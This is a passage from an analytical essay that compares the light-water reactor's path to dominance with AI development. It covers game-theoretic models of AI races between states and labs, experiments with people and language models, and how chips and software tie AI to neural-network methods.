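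The choice for West Germany's first commercial-sized reactor, at Gundremmingen, was between an American boiling-water design and a British gas-graphite one. Two German utilities paid for the American design, and the United States supplied its enriched uranium through Euratom. deLeon (1979), comparing six national programmes in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, treats the decision as a clear signal to reactor firms across Europe. German utilities ordered two more plants under American licences in 1964.

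### Orders ahead of the evidence

In 1963 GE offered to build a 515-megawatt boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, under a fixed-price "turnkey" contract, which made the manufacturer pay for any overrun. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the AEC had quoted the year before. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two firms sold about 14 plants this way, losing more than $750 million on them by one estimate. Another 44 orders followed in the next year and a half, without any fixed price, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Department of Energy.

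The customers knew very little about how such plants would perform. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average one ordered that year was designed for 926. American utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts before the first full-scale commercial plants came online. According to Cowan, Europeans took the rush of American orders as a sign that light water worked, and Europe's willingness to give up gas-graphite reactors reassured American utilities, though neither side had much operating evidence.

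In France the state electricity company, EdF, turned against the gas-graphite reactor that the country's atomic energy commission had developed. By 1967 EdF was citing the recent fall in American reactor prices, though those prices dated from a period when GE and Westinghouse were selling at a loss. French manufacturers also feared they would be unable to export a design nobody else used. President de Gaulle kept to the French design, but his successor, Georges Pompidou, dropped it in late 1969, and the first order for a French-built reactor under an American licence followed in 1970.

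Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to sell below cost to win a market, but the owner of a worse one can do the same with enough money. Gillespie and colleagues find that GE and Westinghouse could bear losses that other firms interested in reactors could not.

The later history of light water doesn't quite fit Arthur's model, in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive. Cowan cites one estimate that suggests some learning, with a first completed plant cutting the cost of future ones by 12% and a second cutting it by a further 4%. But other forces outweighed these savings, and the average real cost of a new American plant rose by 440% between those begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75. Gillespie and colleagues list new safety rules, larger and more complex designs and inexperienced buyers among the likely causes. Light water spread because people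 expected it to become cheap, and most had placed their orders before they learned otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a rival type of reactor would have escaped the same increases.

### Was light water the worse technology?

One argument against light-water reactors is safety. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep giving off heat and may melt the core. Operators of a gas-cooled reactor have more time to act because its large mass of graphite warms up slowly.

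The rest of the case concerns reliability and cost. Cowan compares load factors, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987, the average was 63% for light water and 73% for heavy water, so a heavy-water plant would produce about 16% more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size. Canadian studies also found heavy water cheaper, but Canada had heavy-water reactors to sell, and the size of the advantage depended on assumptions about how well a Canadian utility would run a light-water plant.

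These averages do not control for differences such as national regulation. When Cowan averages by country instead of by reactor, light water looks much better, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their light-water reactors so well, but heavy water stays ahead. Cowan also accepts that nobody can prove light water inferior, because he defines the superior technology as the one that would have yielded the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor, and there is no record of what would have happened if another technology had won.

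Gillespie and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. From 1955, the AEC helped utilities build demonstration plants of several types, and the light-water plants were the most economical and reliable.

| Type | First American test reactor | Demonstration plants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | 1953 | Dresden (1959), Yankee Rowe (1961) and others | Commercial orders from 1963 |
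| Sodium-cooled fast breeder | 1951 | Fermi (1963) | Core meltdown in 1966 |
| Sodium-graphite | 1957 | Hallam (1962) | Equipment failures; AEC gave up the type in 1964 |
| Organic liquid | 1957 | Piqua (1963) | Long delays; AEC ended support in 1963 |
| Heavy water | 1960 | Carolinas-Virginia (1963) | Delays and operating problems |

This may not refute Cowan, because the dates suggest that light water had an advantage before the contest began. Its first test reactors ran seven years before the first heavy-water one, and its makers had the navy's money and experience. A high-temperature gas-cooled plant, Peach Bottom, was ready only in 1967, when the rush of orders was well under way. Heavy water did badly in the United States but well in Canada, where engineers had worked on it since the war. The American results therefore reflected experience as well as design. But a late start can't explain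 everything in the table. The fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it burns, had the earliest test reactor, which partly melted down in 1955.

Britain's experience also casts doubt on the idea that light water crowded out something better. The government backed British designs for decades. *Why British nuclear flopped* recounts that the first British commercial reactors, called Magnox, could also make plutonium for weapons. They had to be several times larger than a water reactor of the same output, and the graphite took painstaking work, according to Atomic Insights' *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors*. In 1964 the government decided to standardise on a more efficient type and chose the British advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American boiling-water one. Construction had serious problems, and by 1973 the state electricity board wanted to import American pressurised-water reactors. Ministers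 refused and backed another British design.

deLeon blames national prestige, and reports critics' complaints that the state authority had put all its research into one technology and shut industry out. So gas-cooled reactors failed commercially in Britain without losing a market to light water at home. Some of that failure may have belonged to the institutions more than the machine, since by 1990 Cowan could report that the advanced gas-cooled reactors had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

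Light water's record has improved as well. Many American plants, built for shorter lives, are now expected to run for 60 years, and France came to get most of its electricity from pressurised-water reactors. Later writers who agree with Cowan's argument do little to test it. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) calls the outcome unfortunate because light water blocked safer and more economical reactors, but refers readers to Cowan's own article. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

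Rofer, a chemist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, identifies a second narrowing that may have done as much harm. From about 1968, Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who directed reactor development at the AEC, put all the division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder. Research on other designs stopped. The national laboratories soon stopped studying loss-of-coolant accidents in light-water reactors too, partly because naval reactors had run for years without serious trouble. The United States never finished its prototype breeder. Rofer thinks continued research might have led to changes in time to prevent the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. This is speculative, especially for Fukushima, where a tsunami cut off the power. Still, the AEC could have continued this research without abandoning light-water reactors, and safety research is most important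 for the dominant design.

### Countries under less pressure

Canada is the best comparison because it had worked on the wartime bomb programme but chose not to build nuclear weapons. The Allies had assigned Canadian researchers to investigate heavy water. After the war, American law cut Canada off from enriched uranium, but it had plenty of natural uranium. Its first power reactor, a 22-megawatt demonstration plant, began supplying electricity in June 1962. By December 1973 Canada was generating 85% more nuclear electricity per person than the United States, according to the president of its state reactor company, whom deLeon quotes. Canada's heavy-water design, Candu, was the one potential competitor left when light water took over the world market in the 1970s, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

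This shows that another path could work, but Canada did not find it by searching more widely than the Americans. It developed a single reactor type, which came out of a wartime assignment, and announced a full-scale plant in 1959, three years before the demonstration reactor was running. Canada succeeded with one design through luck or skill, but *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (DeLeon, 1976) found that the most successful countries typically developed several. *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (Allen, 1976) also advised against concentrating on one project.

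The experience of West Germany and the Soviet Union counts in light water's favour. West Germany started about ten years late, with no weapons programme, and planned five demonstration reactors of different types. Its utilities still preferred light water, though by then American licences and fuel were on offer. The Soviet Union developed at least six types and demonstrated four before settling on pressurised water and a graphite-moderated type. The graphite-moderated type's supposed advantages included greater safety, but a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to avoid depending on American technology, yet it arrived at much the same reactor as Rickover, which suggests that pressurised water had real merits.

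### What carries over to AI

A government that fears a rival may again refuse to wait long enough to learn which technology is better. Any proposal to spend several years on a safer kind of AI before building more of the present kind would closely resemble the AEC's request for more research before Shippingport. If the government refused, later comparisons of the two kinds would partly measure the present kind's head start, just as the American reactor trials partly measured light water's.

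A country that controls a scarce input can also influence which technologies other countries choose. The United States pushed Britain, France and Canada towards reactors that did not need enriched uranium by withholding it, but much of Europe turned to light-water reactors once the United States offered the fuel on good terms. States that control advanced chips have a similar influence, and withholding the chips might, among other effects, increase the variety of AI methods. A jointly funded international AI programme could reduce that variety if its largest contributor paid only for methods it had already tested, as happened under the Euratom agreement.

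Late starters can catch up quickly by adopting the leader's technology, which gives them a reason to follow it. West Germany bought American licences and soon overtook Britain, which had been first to export reactors. AI developers who are behind have a similar reason to copy leading models through distillation, and their copying strengthens the dominant path even without any agreement.

The largest difference between reactors and AI models is timescale. Oyster Creek took about six years from order to operation, and nobody could convert it into a gas-cooled reactor afterwards. A developer can train a new AI model in months and replace it within a year, and many customers can change supplier in an afternoon. Mistakes should therefore show up sooner and be easier to reverse. Data centres last longer than models, but they can run more than one kind of program. Chips designed for today's neural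 networks may still work poorly for other methods.

Reactors were easier to compare than kinds of AI, however. They all produced electricity, so a utility could compare the cost per kilowatt-hour of a Candu and a boiling-water plant. Different kinds of AI may do different work, and a method that is safer because it does less would lose a comparison based on capability alone.

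## How rivalry changes which path states choose

A state that fears a rival can wait to compare technologies or decline to, as the United States did with reactors. The better choice depends on what the rival will do, how bad it is to come second, and how dangerous the quicker technology is. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

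### A game with two paths

Suppose two states are building advanced AI, and each must choose a fast path or a careful one. The numbers are invented for illustration. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The risk of disaster is 30% if the winner took the fast path and 5% if it took the careful one. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of winning. If only one takes the fast path, that state has a 90% chance of winning.

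If both states are careful, they have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. Each then gets 100 or 20 with equal probability, so its average payoff is 0.95 × 60, or 57. If both are fast, the chance of avoiding disaster is 70%, and the average payoff is 0.7 × 60, or 42. If only one is fast, it averages 64.9, mostly from its 63% chance of winning safely, and its careful rival averages 22.1.

A state does better on the fast path whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, the fast path gives the state 64.9 instead of 57, and if the rival is also fast, it gives 42 instead of 22.1. Both states therefore take the fast path and get 42 each, although both would prefer the 57 they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't solve it, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

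The result depends on how dangerous the fast path is.

| Risk of disaster on the fast path | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Both fast | Careful against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57 | 64.9 | 42 | 22.1 |
| 50% | 57 | 46.9 | 30 | 18.5 |
| 80% | 57 | 19.9 | 12 | 13.1 |

At a risk of 50%, a state does best to match its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side races only if it expects the other to. The game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk reaches about 39%. Above about 77%, care is best whatever the rival does, because winning on the fast path is worth little.

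Changing the stakes has a similar effect. At a 30% risk, the game becomes a trust dilemma if losing is worth more than about 41 instead of 20, as it might be if the winner shared its technology, or if the states value a disaster at −35 or worse. But fear of disaster can make states want an agreement without being strong enough to make any of them choose care alone. To choose care against a fast rival, a state would have to value disaster at about −800, because the rival will probably win and the state's restraint lowers the risk of disaster only from 30% to 27.5%.

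The analysis so far assumes that neither state has built anything. Suppose instead that both are already on the fast path, and that each would lose something by leaving it. At a 30% risk, a joint switch raises each side's payoff from 42 to 57 before subtracting that loss, so switching is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 15 for each side. If the loss is larger, the fast path is locked in, and the states are right to stay on it.

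At a 50% risk, both states gain from switching together if the switch costs each of them less than 27. But when its rival switches, a state gets 46.9 by staying behind and 57 minus the cost by following, so it follows willingly only if the cost is below about 10. Between 10 and 27, each state would still gain from a joint switch but would prefer that only its rival switched. Investment in the fast path that raises the cost into this range turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement then needs enforcement because confidence in the other side is no longer enough.

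### Published models of AI races

The best-known model predates the present competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability set by chance and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works and doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where a team is indifferent to who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

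The table applies their formulas to a case where dropping all precautions is worth half of the whole range of capability.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more hostility predictably make a race more dangerous, but the effect of information is surprising. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk, and they seldom win. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has less reason to cut precautions, because doing so may spoil a race it would have won anyway.

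Armstrong's finding may not apply to rivals who can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A likely reason is that a firm can make its own slowdown depend on its rival's only if it can see what the rival is doing. The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, so information can only give them a reason to hurry.

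Armstrong's model provides the start of an argument about paths. In the model, the risk falls when capability matters more than risk-taking, which depends on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks gains little. Two equally hostile rivals would then race more safely on one path than on another.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces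 would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran it would have unprecedented power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably incompatible with American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma. Their argument is persuasive to anyone who accepts its assumptions, but they don't establish how large the dangers are or take a position on how likely a loss of control is. In the worked game, a 30% risk and a 50% risk lead to different advice. If superintelligence would bring only a gradual advantage, states have less military reason to race, and there is less reason to expect a pre-emptive attack.

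*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. There are four possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on four variables: the leader's head start, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence.

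| Outcome | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The feared catastrophe is so bad that racing isn't worthwhile for either |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the other sees a chance to overtake |
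| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's advantage more than catastrophe |

Preemption is most likely when the two states are almost level. A pause is easier to sustain when winning would bring less of an advantage, or when moderate uncertainty keeps both states from being confident that a sprint would succeed. Subversion may undermine a leader's attempt to set an example. If the leader gives up speed for safety, the state behind it may be more tempted to race.

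The most important assumption is that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to a rival. In Armstrong's model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers the two equally bad, so it has nothing to lose by gambling when it expects to be beaten. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the whole benefit of a safe victory, in which case a joint pause can serve each state's own interest. They point to signs that people increasingly see the harm as large, including a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But the model depends on how the two governments see the harm, and the letter and the American poll are little evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

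In models of competing companies, careful behaviour by one competitor may achieve little. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. If the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on the share of compute used for research, it lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the others slow down only partially.

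Laboratories race in Gan's model for two reasons: each wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize before the other motive closes over 90% of the gap between the two probabilities of catastrophe. The share is 69% if full speed carries a 25% risk instead, and lower if the contest is removed second. These figures shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The model adds the comparison with the common limit.

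In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more firms also makes things worse. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, even though they would expect to lose by achieving it. They do so because each fears what happens if another gets there first.

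### Races over the direction of research

Most of these models describe how much a competitor invests in safety or how fast it moves, not which technology it chooses. The three laboratories in Gan's model can spend more on safety research, but they cannot switch to a method that needs less of it. Even if all three had to devote 25% of their compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model would still be 53.6%. Some models from the economics of innovation come closer to representing a choice between paths, but they do not include disasters.

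*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms race to discover projects that are easy but less valuable. A later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022), gives a simple example. During an epidemic, a vaccine would be worth 10 and a drug, which is easier to find, would be worth 6. Once either exists, the other is worth half as much because fewer people need it. Inventing the vaccine first therefore produces a total value of 13 (10 + 3), while inventing the drug first produces 11 (6 + 5).

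To see what competition does, suppose one firm would take an average of ten years to find the vaccine and five to find the drug, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. Once either is invented, all the firms switch to the other. The model gives these average values for each firm, before setup costs.

| Number of firms | All start with the vaccine | One firm starts with the drug, the rest with the vaccine (value to that firm) | All start with the drug |
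|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.27 | – | 7.47 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 4.95 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 3.71 | 3.16 |

A single firm starts with the vaccine. Two firms face a trust dilemma, since each will work on the vaccine if the other does, but if one switches to the drug, the other does best to follow. Three firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by starting with the drug whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had stayed with the vaccine. This happens even though no firm has cut a safety test or miscalculated. Firms choose the quicker project because a firm working on the slower one is likely to see a rival finish something first, and then has only a share in what remains.

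The total loss here is 2 out of 13 because the vaccine is still useful after the drug. If network effects shut out whichever invention came second, the choice would be between 10 and 6. With these numbers, it would take five firms for one to abandon the vaccine, but the loss would be larger and nobody would correct the mistake later.

Bryan and colleagues also prove that raising the rewards of a whole field can make its direction worse. Higher rewards attract more firms, and each firm then cares more about being first. A planner would instead care less about speed, because even a difficult project doesn't take long when many people are working on it. Governments that treat AI as a strategic prize may therefore speed up research while pushing it further towards whatever works soonest.

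To measure the effect, they studied pharmaceutical companies in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before large government subsidies took over. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines, and 17% more on new compounds, if a planner had assigned firms to projects. Most of the vaccine gap arises because companies cannot collect the full social value of a vaccine, rather than because they are racing. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% remains even if they could collect it. This is evidence that racing shifts research towards quicker projects, though the shift was fairly small in this case.

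The comparison with states is limited because everyone knew that a vaccine would be more valuable, whereas nobody has shown that a safer kind of AI would be better once developed. Bryan and Lemus point out that an ideal policy has to take account of inventions that people could have made but didn't. David and the sceptics of lock-in disagree about this same unobservable history.

### Experiments with people and language models

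Another line of research, on how people behave in such games, builds on a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In the model, teams choose safe or unsafe development, unsafe teams advance faster, and teams tend to copy whoever is doing well. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, the unsafe strategy takes over whenever its risk of disaster is below about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams chose safe development. Below about 33%, the speed is worth the risk for society too, so punishing unsafe development would hold back useful innovation. Helping safe teams go faster avoids this problem.

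Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a similar game in pairs. Each person ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average was nine. The company in front at the end won 100, or each got 50 if they tied.

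The winner could also lose everything. The probability rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if it had chosen Unsafe in every round. The analysis covered 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, but participants were not. A separate test of people's attitude to risk also did not predict how they played. The rules may explain part of the first result, because the higher maximum makes constant Unsafe play riskier but leaves an incentive to play Unsafe once. Against a rival who always plays Safe in a nine-round game, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. Even with the 90% maximum, that move adds only a 10% risk of losing everything, and it raises the average payoff from 59 to about 99.

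In analyses the researchers had not planned, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just played Unsafe. These analyses also found that people who began with an Unsafe move tended to make more of them later, although that link weakened in the fullest analysis.

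The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

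Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition. The setback also hurt only the winner, while an AI disaster might hurt everyone. People might be more careful if they could ruin their opponents as well as themselves, or less careful if they thought their opponents would ruin them anyway. The experiment does support the suspicion central to a trust dilemma, that one side's unsafe choice makes the other's more likely.

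In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People differed from one another much more than separate runs of the same model did. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. Human games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

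These percentages don't measure how strongly a model favors safety. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, which replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, play depended on which letter stood for which move. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players here, and neither resembles a government, which has advisers, allies and years to decide.

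Role-play comes closer to that setting but is less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play American and Chinese leaders and technology firms. Firms typically emphasised safety to governments but neglected it internally. Races often ended with the losing side using force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination, which players found hard to achieve and even harder to trust. However, the designers built the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the findings are the impressions of its own facilitators.

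### Whether there is a race

In all these models, whoever comes first wins a prize. Arbel and Tokson argue that the prize is small. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI has no such end point, and a lead lasts only until others copy it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but rivals now knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Customers also switch easily between models, so being first doesn't secure a market.

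Some technological leads do last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Arbel and Tokson argue that those leads rest on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy, while knowledge about AI spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. They take more seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. But they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to give rivals time to develop self-improving AI too. This is their main disagreement with Katzke and Futerman, whose idea of a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap that competitors cannot match.

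Even if Arbel and Tokson are right about the value of being first, that would not show that there is no race, because competitors who are mistaken about that value can still take extra risks to get there first. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one, as each country reads the other's investment as a threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it.

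In the worked game, persuading both governments that a lead is temporary would be like raising the value of second place. Once that value passed 41, each would prefer to be careful if the other was. Gan reaches a similar result by supposing that every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. But in practice knowledge leaks with a delay, and a four-month lead may be long enough to be worth competing for.

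### Whether speed could make rivals safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that slower development is safer. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Kreps argues that faster and more open development would shorten the period before AGI. AGI itself might then help leaders predict how an adversary would read a blockade or a sanction, which would make wars caused by misunderstanding less likely.

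Her argument depends on openness as much as speed. She assumes that governments can observe signs of progress, such as test results and the compute used in training, and acknowledges that a state that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. In the same book, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short in any case, and the lack of time to prepare is the greater worry.

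Brundage offers evidence that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Companies used to hold some models back for many months, but now they typically describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks, though better procedures may explain part of the change. The three leading American developers also state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. The same pressure could discourage the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count and its abilities hard to assess, so two states might each conclude from the same evidence that it was ahead.

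Kreps's concern about uncertainty still counts against changing paths. Rivals on the same path can compare themselves fairly easily. If one switched to an unfamiliar method, the other might not know whether the one that switched had fallen behind or was about to leap ahead. Switching would be less alarming if both did it together, or if the state that moved first let others see what it was building.

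### Whether rivals explore more than a planner

Competition can also help to find a better path. A single authority may back the wrong method, while independent rivals have reasons to try different ones. *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes*, in Network Law Review, describes how firms choose between the frontier and a niche, how far they depart from existing technology, and how setbacks at the frontier push innovation in new directions. In *Distorted Innovation*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes an intermediate view. He assumes that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but argues that harms to others and differences in profit margins can still distort the direction they take.

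Rivalry can lead states to explore different methods without any planner. Suppose two states compete for a prize of 100, method A has a 50% chance of working, and method B has a 40% chance. If both states back A, they share the prize half the time and get 25 each on average. A state that switches to B wins outright if only B works and shares the prize if both methods work, so it gets 30 on average. It therefore has a reason to switch, which raises the chance that at least one method works from 50% to 70%.

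If method B's chance of working is below one in three, both states stay with method A, even though trying B would make success more likely. If B is also slower, so that the state with A always wins when both methods work, neither state tries B unless it is more likely to work than A. States racing for speed are least likely to explore slower methods, which include most proposals to make AI safer first.

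The history of reasoning models includes examples of both effects. After o1, competitors redirected their work towards an approach that someone else had proved instead of exploring new ones. But Arbel and Tokson note that the shift to better algorithms gave Chinese laboratories more room to innovate, and that pressure to do more with less compute has pushed them towards efficiency. Rivals with different resources may explore different approaches even when they have the same goal.

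A planner doesn't guarantee variety either. In the model by Bryan and colleagues, the planner assigns everyone to the vaccine first and then to the drug, which is the efficient order when the value of each is known in advance. When those values aren't known, a planner may still put everything into one project, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the breeder reactor. But states can change direction together without appointing such a planner. They could agree to leave one dangerous path and keep competing on the others, so that each would still have a reason to try something its rivals had overlooked.

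## What ties AI to its present methods, and the proposed alternatives

In the worked game with a 30% risk of disaster, two states already on the fast path benefited overall from leaving it together only if each lost less than 15 in the switch. Nobody has measured that loss for AI, but its main sources include chips, software, skills, tests, debts and, increasingly, AI systems that do AI research. Some of these would hinder almost any change of method, while others would hinder only a change to methods very unlike today's. The difference matters because most of the best-known proposals for safer AI still use neural networks.

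### Chips made for one kind of calculation

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each step is simple and few steps depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas in computing have often succeeded or failed according to how well they suited the available hardware and software. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because of this fit, not because it is better than its rivals.

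For decades, neural networks lost out to other approaches to AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors, which work through instructions largely one at a time, could not train networks with many layers. The specialised AI machines of the time mostly suited rule-based programs. In the 2000s, researchers began to solve this problem by training networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers had developed for video games and film animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

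Chipmakers now design chips for neural networks, which makes other methods more expensive to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for image recognition that was meant to handle rotated objects better. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, because some of its operations can't easily be expressed as matrix multiplication. If a method runs at a twentieth of the usual speed, its researchers can run one experiment for every twenty their rivals run on the same budget.

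Researchers with a new method could commission a chip for it. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years. Investors are therefore unlikely to fund the chip until researchers show that the method works, which they may be unable to do without the chip. Dvorak's keyboard had the same problem, since typists and typewriter makers each had little reason to adopt it before the other did. Methods that need hardware made of new materials would have to wait longer, 10 to 20 years.

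The amount of hardware built for the present method keeps growing. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. TPUs give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but like Nvidia's chips, they are built for matrix multiplication. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, which suggests that hardware is improving fastest at what today's products need.

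*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to language models. Most of them write one word at a time, whereas text diffusion drafts a whole passage and refines it in several rounds. The paper warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. The paper does not show that it would be, and Hooker acknowledges that such claims are hard to test.

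### Software, skills and tests

Until the mid-1990s, AI students typically learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but cumbersome for writing neural networks. Programming tools now favor neural networks, especially those that run on Nvidia's software, CUDA. The equivalents for Chinese chips are unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Programmers avoid them when they can, which leaves fewer people to find and fix the bugs.

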